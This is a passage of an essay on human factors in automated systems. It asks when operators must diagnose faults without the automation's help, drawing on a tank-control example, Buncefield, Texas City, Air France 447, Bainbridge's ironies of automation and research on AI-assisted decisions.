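Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a language model could outperform both the model alone and people alone in controlled settings. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, two AI models argued for opposing answers before judges who lacked information that the models had. The debate raised the judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent. This is good evidence for the objection, because the judges usually reached the right answer without knowing everything that supported it. However, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped less, or not at all, when the judges had the same information as the models.

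The combined experiments make it harder to treat the person's own knowledge as irrelevant, though they don't refute the objection, since a better arrangement might have helped many of the pairs that did badly. A person who knows the task well can often tell which of the AI's answers to reject. This is one likely reason why pairs gained when the person was the stronger member, although the experiments differed in other ways too. As AI overtakes experts at more tasks, the person will be the stronger member in fewer pairs. Margondai and colleagues conclude that where the AI is already stronger, adding a person has repeatedly made decisions worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

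### Can a display be aware?

Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, rejects the idea that a system can have awareness, arguing that inanimate objects are not aware of anything. In Endsley's view, a display is a source of awareness, and the information on it counts as situation awareness only once the decision maker has taken it in. Endsley also sees a practical danger in the distributed theory, because it seems to imply that all is well as long as the necessary awareness is somewhere in the system. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agrees with Endsley about the errors in rival accounts.

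Stanton and colleagues call the gas analyser aware only in the sense that it holds relevant information. So the objection that inanimate objects cannot be aware, though reasonable as a point about English, does less harm to the theory. Someone who dislikes the word "awareness" here can say "information" instead and keep nearly all of the theory.

The theory has an answer to the more serious worry about "somewhere in the system". Stanton and colleagues define distributed situation awareness as knowledge "activated" for a specific task, so an unread fact in a filing cabinet doesn't count. Members also have to pass information on, in exchanges the theory calls transactions. Salmon and colleagues imagine a doctor in court after a patient has died from a combination of drugs that had caused the patient problems eighteen years earlier in another state. The doctor testifies that this information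 was somewhere in the system but never arrived, and that the system therefore failed. On this account, the system lacked awareness even though it held the record.

Salmon and colleagues go on to argue, partly out of concern for fairness, that systems rather than individuals lose situation awareness. In 2007 a truck hit a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang in Australia, killing 11 people on the train. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train, and did not notice that the warning lights were flashing. The driver was charged and then acquitted by a jury. Salmon and colleagues blame the wider system: features of the site hid the train, nobody had passed on reports of earlier near misses, and a risk assessment had delayed the installation of barriers by understating the danger.

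Those details explain much more than the phrase "loss of situation awareness" does, no matter who is said to have lost it. The argument is less convincing when it becomes general. To explain why a system lost awareness, Salmon and colleagues say that awareness is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the members' interactions and no member has it alone. That doesn't explain why it failed on a particular day. They also criticise the railway for fitting barriers and better lights after the crash, because they think this treats the driver as the only problem. This criticism is a little odd, since they count the delay in fitting barriers among the system's failings.

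By 2017, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues had softened their position, concluding in a review that no theory of situation awareness is best for every problem. Theories about individuals suit stable tasks with an accepted correct method, while theories about systems suit changing situations in which many people and machines interact. They accept that an investigator may sometimes need to return to studying the individual. An operator facing a jammed float alone seems to be such a case, although the plant around the operator is also a system.

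### Provided that the system has the information

The objection is that individuals need not know everything, provided that the system has the information. Endsley's worry and the doctor's testimony both concern that condition. For the system to have the information, some member must detect the relevant fact, and it must reach whoever can act on it, in time and in a form that this person or machine can use.

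Salmon reports that when distributed awareness fails, the fault most often lies in the exchange of information between people and machines. In one collision, an automated vehicle had detected an obstacle in the road but did not alert the person inside. Salmon attributes this to designers not fully considering what information the automation needed to pass on, rather than to a malfunction. Researchers of the same school also interpret the loss of Air France flight 447 as a failure of exchange. The remedy is to work out beforehand who will need what information, when and in what format, which designers can do well for situations they have thought of.

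The Buncefield supervisors had no access to flow data that people elsewhere had, and the tank's operator would be in the same position if the flow meter's reading went to another office. Without a flow meter, somebody would have to think to check the valve or climb the ladder.

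## Tight coupling and operation outside the design

The reply to the objection is about situations that designers have not thought of. It holds that in some of them most of the joint cognitive system is out of reach. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some situations lie outside the automation's design envelope.
2. In those situations, the automation's information may be missing or wrong.
3. When the process is tightly coupled, the people present cannot get help from anyone else in time.
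4. So whatever diagnosis takes place must come from the people present.

A diagnosis would have to come from the people present, but they may be unable to make one, and the plant may not need one. If the tank overflows into a large basin, for example, the operator can leave the jammed float until morning. An operator must be able to diagnose faults alone only if an accident would be serious, nothing simpler would prevent it, and a person could make the diagnosis in the time available.

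### What designers can list beforehand

The first premise is nearly false for some machines. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) uses the engineer Kim Vicente's distinction between closed and open systems. A lift is fairly closed. Its shaft contains nothing else and its doors open only at certain floors, so designers can define and measure almost all the conditions it will operate in. Street traffic is open, and designers have to imagine what might happen in it. The digital controllers on airliner engines are at the closed end, and are so reliable that pilots could not make flights safer by controlling the engines directly.

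The tank is nearly closed too. After one flood, an engineer could easily add jammed floats to the list of faults the controller must handle, but somebody has to think of a fault before adding it. A general rule such as "stop if anything looks odd" doesn't quite avoid the problem, because somebody still has to define "odd", and a steady reading of 1.9 metres looks normal.

Learned models make the list harder to write. Engineers can read the ordinary controller's rule and work out what it will do with any reading. Suppose the plant replaces that controller with a model trained on five years of the plant's records. Training adjusts many internal values until the model's outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the conditions under which the fit will hold. The makers can list the ranges of level, flow and temperature in the records, but new values could fall inside every range and still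 form a combination that never occurred there. Tests help less than they would with a simple rule, since good behaviour with the float jammed at 1.9 metres is only weak evidence about what the model will do at 2.1.

A learned model therefore has a tested range but no complete written account of where it works. A model trained on hundreds of plants might still handle a jammed float even if none of its makers had thought of one. But the operator can't know beforehand which unlisted faults it will handle.

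### Five kinds of beyond-design behaviour

Automation outside its envelope can go wrong in ways that are obvious or almost invisible. The tank could produce at least five kinds of trouble:

| Kind | Example | What the operator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outright loss | The controller loses power | A blank panel |
| Silent failure | The program freezes and keeps sending the same valve position | The valve stays still when demand changes |
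| Correct action on false input | The float jams at 1.9 metres and the valve opens | A steady level beside a wide-open valve |
| Correct action in an unforeseen setting | Workers drain the tank to repair it, and the controller refills it | Nothing wrong with any reading |
| Compensation that hides a growing fault | The tank leaks, and the controller lets in more liquid | A normal level, but a rising inflow |

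In the last case, the controller can hide a leak of up to 30 cubic metres an hour, which is all the valve can supply beyond what the process uses. The level will stay at 2 metres until the leak exceeds that rate, and then it will start to fall with the valve already fully open. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until it is beyond control, and proposed that the automation monitor the things it adjusts, here the valve, for unusual movements.

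Researchers have disagreed about which of these count as failures of the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that some definitions are too narrow and others too broad, and uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow ones. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) gives the categories Skraaning and Jamieson proposed. Elementary failures are faults in the automation itself, such as lost power, broken hardware or programming errors. Systemic failures involve the equipment around the automation or the setting it works in, and include false sensor data, automatic systems that work against each other, hidden component faults, and automation that works as intended outside its design basis. A third category covers breakdowns between people and automation, such as when a system enters a hidden mode or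 blocks something the operator urgently needs to do. Skraaning and Jamieson list human and organisational slips, such as poor training, separately.

The first two kinds in the table are mostly elementary failures, and the other three are systemic. Laboratory experiments have mainly used sudden losses of an automatic function, which are easier to stage and probably easier to notice. Good performance in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how soon someone would find a leak masked by the controller. Skraaning's group in Halden, Norway, has been testing operators one at a time on a simulated small reactor, using scenarios in which the automation masks faults in the process.

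One of Skraaning's examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software responded to false sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down in two fatal accidents. Skraaning says the automation worked "flawlessly and according to the design intentions". Van Paassen and colleagues, replying to the proposed categories, point out that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them. To a pilot, erroneous behaviour is a failure of the automation even if the faulty part was a sensor that engineers would count separately. This seems right for deciding what a pilot must be able to handle.

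Another of their examples shows that the second premise should say the automation's information *or its response* may be wrong. When a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX, the flight deck door opened automatically, as it was meant to when the cabin lost pressure, but it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. The information about cabin pressure was correct, but the designers had not foreseen where the door would end up.

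A better display would make some of these failures much less serious. In another reply, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it is performing as designed. Showing the inflow next to the level would help the tank's operator find both the leak and the jammed float. But even a complete display of the controller's state would not show that there were workers in the tank.

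Van Paassen and colleagues also imagine a person watching the false sensor signal that the 737 MAX software acted on. It indicated a dangerously high nose angle from the start of the flight, while the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally. Someone who knew how aircraft behave could have concluded that the sensor was faulty. The pilots could not make this comparison because their instruments did not show the signal. In 2024, van Paassen and colleagues thought that automation could not reason this way. AI models now can if they have the data, but an ordinary controller does not contain such a model.

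### Bad advice about a thunderstorm

Experienced people who are present and have plenty of data may still fail to reject a bad answer once they have seen it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to reroute an aircraft around bad weather. Ten sketched their own routes on a map while the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they chose. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route at the start.

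In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it chose an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might well have merged. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at the start chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for advice and one of the ten who only sketched. With such small groups, the difference between four and one could easily be chance.

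Nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, so most were not just accepting the first answer. Several drew a western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end. They then took the computer's eastern route without examining it in the same way. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better. A pilot who had sketched routes without automatic suggestions also chose the eastern route and said the western one was better, so bad advice was not the only cause of bad choices.

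A simpler case produced a clearer difference. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer accepted one that passed fairly close to a storm, while only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose it. Six of those ten stayed farther away, though both routes were acceptable. Drawing the route one leg at a time had made them zoom in on the part near the storm, and they began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Layton and colleagues admit that they had not expected forecast uncertainty to matter in this case, even though they had designed the experiment to study how pilots dealt with it.

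Working without suggestions also led to some poor routes. In a third case, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. One pilot on the San Antonio flight went all the way round the storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route. A rule that pilots must always plan unaided would therefore prevent some bad decisions and cause others.

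In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers. They argue that systems are brittle, meaning they tend to fail in situations their designers did not anticipate, because no one can design for every scenario. The usual "safety valve" is a person who makes the final decision. However, they found that a recommendation early in the person's own work could change how that person assessed the situation, as well as which solution they chose. An operator who can diagnose a fault unaided may therefore be less able to do so after seeing the automation's answer. The San Antonio weather was based on real data, so the program's limits lay well within the conditions an airline might meet.

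Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, meaning a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it to the edge of what it can handle. In a 2018 paper on the theory, Woods argues that every person, team or machine has a limited capacity to adapt, and that surprises will sometimes use it up. Others in the network then have to lend some of theirs, as when a hospital ward calls in staff from another ward. This resembles the view that ability belongs to the whole system, and it seems to describe well how organisations survive surprises. But lending capacity takes time, and if trouble spreads faster than others can respond, the people on site have only the spare capacity they started with.

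Bainbridge wanted automation itself to "fail obviously" rather than decline gradually. This is compatible with what Woods wants, because people can start adapting sooner if the machine's failure is obvious.

### Whether there is enough time

A person can prevent an accident only if:

time before irreversible harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The tank above the furnace allows 40 minutes. Suppose its operator passes by every 30 minutes and, in the worst case, takes 30 minutes to notice that something is wrong, eight to understand it, one to decide what to do, and three to reach the valve and close it. That makes 42 minutes, two more than the tank allows. Training that halved the time to understand the problem would cut the total to 38. Making the rounds every 20 minutes instead would cut it to 32 without any extra expertise.

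How long a failure takes to notice depends on its kind. A blank panel is noticed almost at once, while a leak hidden by the controller could go unnoticed for weeks. Someone who has not been controlling the process can also be slow to understand it. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator would probably not have that long in an emergency.

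The same test applies to outside help. If the operator notices the problem after 20 minutes and an engineer needs another 40 to answer the call and find the fault, help comes after an hour. An operator who could finish alone in 32 minutes would then be essential for any accident that takes between 32 and 60 minutes to develop. This operator would be too late for a faster accident, and a slower one would leave time for the engineer to help, provided that the operator had noticed the problem and called. The reply to the objection therefore applies to accidents within a time range that depends on the plant and its staff, and the tank's forty minutes fall within it.

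Bainbridge divided failures in a similar way. If a failure develops within a few seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever that costs. If engineers can't provide this and a failure would have unacceptable consequences, they shouldn't build the plant. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand, though Bainbridge preferred automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap. For failures between these extremes, operators might "buy time" with responses they have practised until they hardly need to think about them.

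Closing the valve gives the operator of the tank more time, and it works rather well. If the operator closes it after half an hour, the level will be 3.5 metres and the process will then take an hour and three quarters to empty the tank, which is long enough to telephone an engineer. The operator has to suspect that something is wrong, but can diagnose the fault after closing the valve. This is a serious problem for the view that an operator must always understand a fault before intervening.

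A practised response can also be the wrong one. If the float had jammed at 2.1 metres, an operator trained to shut the valve would have done nothing useful as the tank emptied. Bainbridge thought written procedures had the same limitation, because they can't cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge added that it is ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

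### Central control and local judgement

Perrow thought some plants need two incompatible kinds of organisation. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by how tightly coupled they were and by what he called interactive complexity, which is how much their parts can affect one another in ways people do not expect and cannot readily see. The tank above the furnace is tightly coupled but simple, since anyone can see where the liquid will go. If the furnace's fuel controller also used the level reading, a jammed float would upset both machines, and the operator might spend half an hour looking for a fault in the furnace.

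Perrow classified dams as tightly coupled and fairly simple, universities as loosely coupled and complex, and nuclear plants as both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling favours central control because there is no time to discuss the response, so managers decide on it beforehand and staff practise it. Complexity favours local judgement because the people nearest the process need freedom to investigate things that managers did not expect. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

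Diagnosis on site requires local judgement in the same plants where Perrow thought central control was also necessary. There is some evidence that the two can coexist. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s, found a strict hierarchy in which even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. But letting a junior operator decide that a sensor is wrong, and run a plant on that basis, requires much more trust than letting a sailor give a simple order to stop that everyone has agreed on in advance.

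Engineers may avoid part of the dilemma by building processes that leave more time. Makers of small modular reactors, smaller than conventional ones and partly factory-built, say that passive safety features and more automation will let the reactors run with fewer operators. If the reactors do cool themselves for long enough, the third premise will be false for many faults, because help will have time to arrive. However, *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, notes that no reliable operating experience yet supports the assumption about staffing.

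### From eighty experts to a crew of four

Spaceflight allows a fairly clean comparison of diagnosis with and without expert help, because signal delay can remove the help without changing the fault. In *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues counted 362 anomalies on the 11 crewed Apollo missions, or about 33 per mission. The International Space Station had 67 high-priority anomalies from 2002 to 2019. Of these, 18 were incidents in the vehicle's own subsystems that needed urgent diagnosis, about one a year. These counts make it hard to believe that careful engineering will prevent every surprise, though they don't show how many of the faults lay outside the design envelope of any automation.

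Station crews can rely on more than 80 experts on the ground who know far more than they do and are ready to respond at once. These experts cover 22 specialities, have over 600 years of combined experience, and use data that is often not available on board. Crews learn to follow the experts' procedures to the letter. No one in this system needs to know everything, and it has worked well for decades.

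On a mission to Mars, a signal could take up to 20 minutes in each direction. Suppose the ground team needs 20 minutes to diagnose a fault from the vehicle's data. The station crew would have an answer after about 20 minutes, but the Mars crew could wait an hour. If the fault caused irreversible harm between those times, the same experts could save the station but not the Mars vehicle. A leak that takes two days to become dangerous would leave the ground team time to help either crew.

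McTigue and colleagues expected a crew of about four to take over much of this urgent work, with help from better onboard tools. They doubted that AI could simply reproduce the experience of Mission Control. Today's models, developed since then, could probably do more of the diagnosis than they expected, as long as the models did not rely on the same faulty sensor as the vehicle's automation.

Former astronauts and flight controllers told McTigue and colleagues that future crews would need a far deeper understanding of their vehicle than current training gives them. These crews would have to diagnose faults that no procedure covered, and know how an action in one subsystem would affect the others and how soon.

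## What a person needs in order to diagnose without the automation

Even astronauts and plant operators who understand their equipment well still have to work out what caused an odd reading. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) watched nuclear control room crews do this on training simulators. They analysed 38 cases, covering two kinds of emergency at two plants. The crews had detailed written procedures, but the researchers designed the emergencies so that following the procedures would not be enough.

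### The steps of a diagnosis

In one emergency, water leaked from the high-pressure system that cools the reactor into a connected low-pressure system. The early alarms indicated falling pressure and then radiation inside the containment building, as they would for an ordinary leak there. But the radiation came from a tank in the building that had burst after a relief valve on the low-pressure system vented into it. To discover this, the crews had to think about which pipes led where.

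Roth and colleagues describe how people diagnose faults. They have expectations about what the plant should be doing and notice something that doesn't fit. They think of an explanation and look for other evidence that should exist if the explanation is right. They choose a response, possibly before they are sure, and watch whether the plant reacts as expected. If it doesn't, they revise the explanation or the response.

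In the other emergency, the plant had lost the water supply that carries away its heat, and a relief valve was leaking. The crews' efforts to restore cooling also affected the reactor system, so a change there did not by itself indicate another fault. Most crews recognised that their own actions could not explain the whole change. In each scenario, at least one crew (about 10 per cent) had trouble finding and dealing with the source of the problem. These crews worked in teams and had working instruments, so a lone operator with a screen that might be wrong would probably do worse.

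### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or a written procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person has no rule for the situation and has to work out a goal, use a mental model of how the system functions, and predict what each possible action would do.

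The same instrument can serve all three. In Rasmussen's example, an operator keeps a flow meter's needle at a set point by adjusting a valve, which is a matter of skill. If the valve is closed and the meter still shows a flow, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. If it still shows a flow after recalibration, the operator has to work out where the liquid could be going, and one possibility is a leak.

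A level gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in a little over three months, according to the Competent Authority. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. This got the display working, but nobody properly identified why the gauge kept sticking. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) explains that the psychologist James Reason classified errors by Rasmussen's levels, with slips and lapses at the skill level and mistakes at the rule and knowledge levels. The supervisors had a rule for a stuck gauge, and applying it to a gauge that needed repair would be a rule-based mistake.

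A rule can only cover a situation that somebody has met or imagined. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, therefore distinguish events that are unfamiliar only to operators from events that designers haven't anticipated either. Operators can handle the first kind with a procedure or tool that the designers provided, but they have to improvise for the second. Rasmussen quotes testimony to Congress about this difficulty from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. One operator had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which assumed the kind of accident the designers expected. Another said that the crew kept trying to find the right procedure, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

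Knowledge-based reasoning is slow and can go badly wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by Egon Brunswik in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied more than ten times as much as the answers judged by eye. An operator who misplaces a decimal point might similarly look for a thousand missing litres instead of a hundred.

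Experts also manage without this kind of reasoning surprisingly often. Gary Klein and colleagues studied over a hundred non-routine decisions in fields such as firefighting, and found that experts often recognised what to do without comparing options. But a fire commander can see much of the fire, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen point out that operators of complex plants usually can't observe the important properties directly.

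### A hundred missing litres

Suppose the plant has a second, smaller tank, 2 metres high with a floor of one square metre, so that every 10 litres adds a centimetre to the level. The screen shows the level at its target of 1.5 metres. For ten minutes the flow meters have shown 50 litres a minute going in and 40 coming out, but the indicated level hasn't moved. According to the meters, 100 more litres have gone in than come out, which should have raised the level by 10 centimetres.

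One explanation is a leak of 10 litres a minute, which the controller is making up for by letting in more liquid. Another is that demand from the process recently fell from 50 litres a minute to 40, but the float has jammed at the target, so the controller hasn't responded. A third is that one of the flow meters is wrong and no liquid is missing. If both meters are accurate to within 2 per cent, between 82 and 118 litres are missing, so the third explanation would need a much larger meter error.

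The tank has a sight glass, an upright glass tube joined to the tank near the top and bottom, in which the liquid stands as high as it does inside. The operator can read it and then shut the inlet and outlet valves for a few minutes:

| Explanation | Sight glass now | Sight glass with both valves shut |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1.5 metres | Falls a centimetre a minute |
| Stuck level sensor | 1.6 metres | Stays at 1.6 metres |
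| Wrong flow meter | 1.5 metres | Stays at 1.5 metres |

The operator can identify a stuck sensor from the first reading and tell a leak from a bad meter by shutting the valves. The operator still needs to know the plant. If the level falls but the floor is dry, the operator may remember a drain line to another tank that neither meter measures. If the lower connection of the sight glass is blocked, the glass will keep showing the old level and make a stuck sensor look like a leak.

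If the sensor is stuck, the tank will overflow in 40 minutes. An operator who can't reach the sight glass immediately can switch the inlet valve to manual and reduce the inflow to 40 litres a minute. This is sensible under all three explanations. With a stuck sensor the level stops rising, and with a leak or a wrong meter it falls by no more than about a centimetre a minute, so the tank would take roughly two and a half hours to empty. If the sight glass later shows that the level is still rising, none of the three explanations fully accounts for it, and the operator should look for liquid coming in by another route.

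All this works only if the fault doesn't affect the flow readings. Suppose that the level and both flows reach the screen through one computer, which froze ten minutes ago. The hundred missing litres were then calculated from old readings, and the operator may look for a leak that doesn't exist. It would be worse if the computer had frozen when both flows were 40. The real inflow could rise to 50 and the tank would fill while the screen still showed the flows in balance. The operator would need to check the sight glass or a dial on the pipe itself.

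The supervisors at Buncefield had a similar problem. In theory, they could have estimated the flow in the pipeline from how fast the tank was filling, but the filling rate came from the gauge that had stuck.

At the BP refinery in Texas City, a distillation tower overfilled before the explosions of 23 March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the indicated level had been falling while the real level rose. Shortly before the explosions, the screen showed about 8 feet of liquid when there were 158. The reading seemed right to the operator, who expected the level to drop as the tower heated up. The sight glass was too dirty to read. The inflow and outflow were on different screens, and no calculation compared them.

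The operator also took the silence of a separate high-level alarm as confirmation that the level had dropped. The operating staff didn't know that the alarm should go off at 78 per cent of the sensor's range. The screen had shown 97 per cent that morning, so anyone who knew the setting could have concluded that the alarm was broken.

### Five requirements

To diagnose the fault and deal with it, the tank's operator needs:

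1. evidence that doesn't pass through the suspect automation;
2. knowledge of how the process works;
3. an up-to-date picture of what it is doing;
4. enough time;
5. the authority to act.

Vicente and Rasmussen explain that a fault breaks at least one of the constraints a working plant obeys, such as the rule that liquid entering a tank must either stay there or leave. To detect the fault, the operator needs every quantity in the broken constraint, which for the tank means the inflow, the outflow and the level. Designers can't know beforehand which constraint a fault will break, so Vicente and Rasmussen want displays to show every constraint relevant to the plant's goals. They admit that operators may still overlook or misinterpret what is on the display.

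Knowledge of the process is difficult to keep in reserve. Bainbridge argues that people develop it only by using it and seeing whether it works, and that they recall it more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. Teaching it in a classroom without practical exercises doesn't help much, because people have no framework to fit it into. In 1983 there was already some concern that automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. (Researchers have since measured the loss of such skills.)

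Bainbridge describes the up-to-date picture as the results of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, not just a set of current readings. For example, an operator who has been running the tank might remember that demand fell after lunch and expect the inlet valve to have closed slightly by now. Someone who has just arrived sees only that the level is 1.5 metres, as it should be. On the night of the Buncefield overflow, the supervisors may have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. The display for the tank that overflowed was at or near the back of a stack of four other windows on the only screen.

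Operators spend part of the available time waiting for the evidence to become clear. After one minute, the small tank's level is only a centimetre too high, which ripples could easily hide. After ten minutes the difference is obvious, but the operator has ten fewer minutes to act. In the larger tank, with a floor of 10 square metres, 100 litres would raise the level by only one centimetre. Other work also takes up time. In an earlier simulator study that Roth and colleagues describe, crews of training instructors did most of their diagnosing when the procedures kept them less busy.

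Operators may have authority without realising it. In one of the simulated emergencies, the procedures allowed crews to start a safety system at their own discretion if conditions got worse. Most crews didn't recognise this choice, and most let conditions deteriorate until they reached more explicit instructions.

A person with authority also needs a way to exercise it. The screen at Buncefield had a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected, and some supervisors didn't know this. To stop the pipeline filling the tank, they would have had to telephone another terminal, set off the tank's high-level switch or use an alarm point on the neighbouring site. Staff also understood that this pipeline had priority, because slowing it could mean a financial penalty.

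### Checking a machine that decides better

Even an operator with all five may not be watching when the fault begins. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

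Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer can consider more factors, more quickly, than a person can, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how the operator should do even that. In one study Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

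The missing litres suggest that the task is only partly impossible. An operator can be much worse than the controller at choosing valve positions and still know that 100 litres must have gone somewhere. It takes far less skill to find that a result breaks a physical constraint than to produce a better result. But this check can't catch bad decisions that break no constraint. A controller that wasted energy by pumping liquid in and out unnecessarily would pass, because no liquid would be missing.

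### When the machine is opaque and keeps changing

A learned model is hard to understand as well as to test. According to Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), even a system's developers often don't know which features of a situation it uses. Users have to work out from experience how the system behaves, and research that Endsley cites found that their ideas about it are often wrong and very hard to correct. If the system keeps learning or its developers update it, even an accurate idea can become out of date without the user noticing.

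If a learned model replaces the tank's controller, the operator can't easily tell a fault from the model's control strategy. With the old controller, a wide-open valve and a level on target would be a reason to suspect a fault. The new model might have opened the valve because it predicts that demand will rise in half an hour, or because last week's update changed how it works. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley says that people are "left guessing" and that research shows they aren't good at it.

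People are also poor judges of how much they know about a situation, and an operator who feels well informed has little reason to check a sight glass. Endsley's analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between people's actual situation awareness and their own ratings of it. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, and 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent.

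Two more of Endsley's ironies concern advice from AI. People tend to start from the system's recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, so they can adopt its hidden biases, much as the pilots' assessments of the weather changed after they saw the computer's route. A system that answers in fluent, confident language can also leave out clues to its reliability, such as where the information came from. Endsley's remaining irony, that AI is not very intelligent, is much less true now, but more capable systems make the other four worse. Endsley argues that the more reliable automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know when they have to take over.

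Explanations from the AI might help, but Endsley thinks they are of limited use when people don't have time to study them. A display of what the system currently perceives, predicts and plans to do is more likely to be useful, and two reviews found that such displays improved people's awareness. A display for the tank might show that the model is filling it early because it predicts higher demand, which would explain the open valve.

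## Cases in which operators had to diagnose for themselves

Operators in real emergencies have rarely had a display that explained what the automation was doing. Three aviation cases and one nuclear accident show how people have managed without one. In each case, a faulty sensor or valve made some readings false or misleading, and investigators later worked out what the operators could have known.

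### Air France 447

An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the probes of an Airbus A330 flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the next few minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

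The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, so two copilots were in charge.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The pilot not flying says "we've lost the speeds" |
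| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

At first, the pilots needed to do very little. According to the BEA's simulation, if the pilot flying had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. Instead, the pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed quickly.

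The pilots had good evidence that didn't depend on the probes. They could see the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust, which were all they needed for the unreliable airspeed procedure. In that procedure, the crew sets a known pitch and thrust, which keeps the speed safe whatever the display shows. Neither copilot called for it. Both had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but not at high altitude, and without the stream of failure messages they now faced.

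They also failed to recognise the stall. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the airframe shook, but neither copilot mentioned either. The BEA suggests several reasons. Two very short stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have seemed false. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, because pilots had learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall, and one message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, which determines whether they stall.

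The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A pilot who tested an explanation by watching how the aircraft reacted would have reached the wrong conclusion.

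By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The copilots said they had lost control and tried everything. The captain, who had not seen how the trouble began, did not identify the stall either, and everyone on board died.

### Two explanations and their remedies

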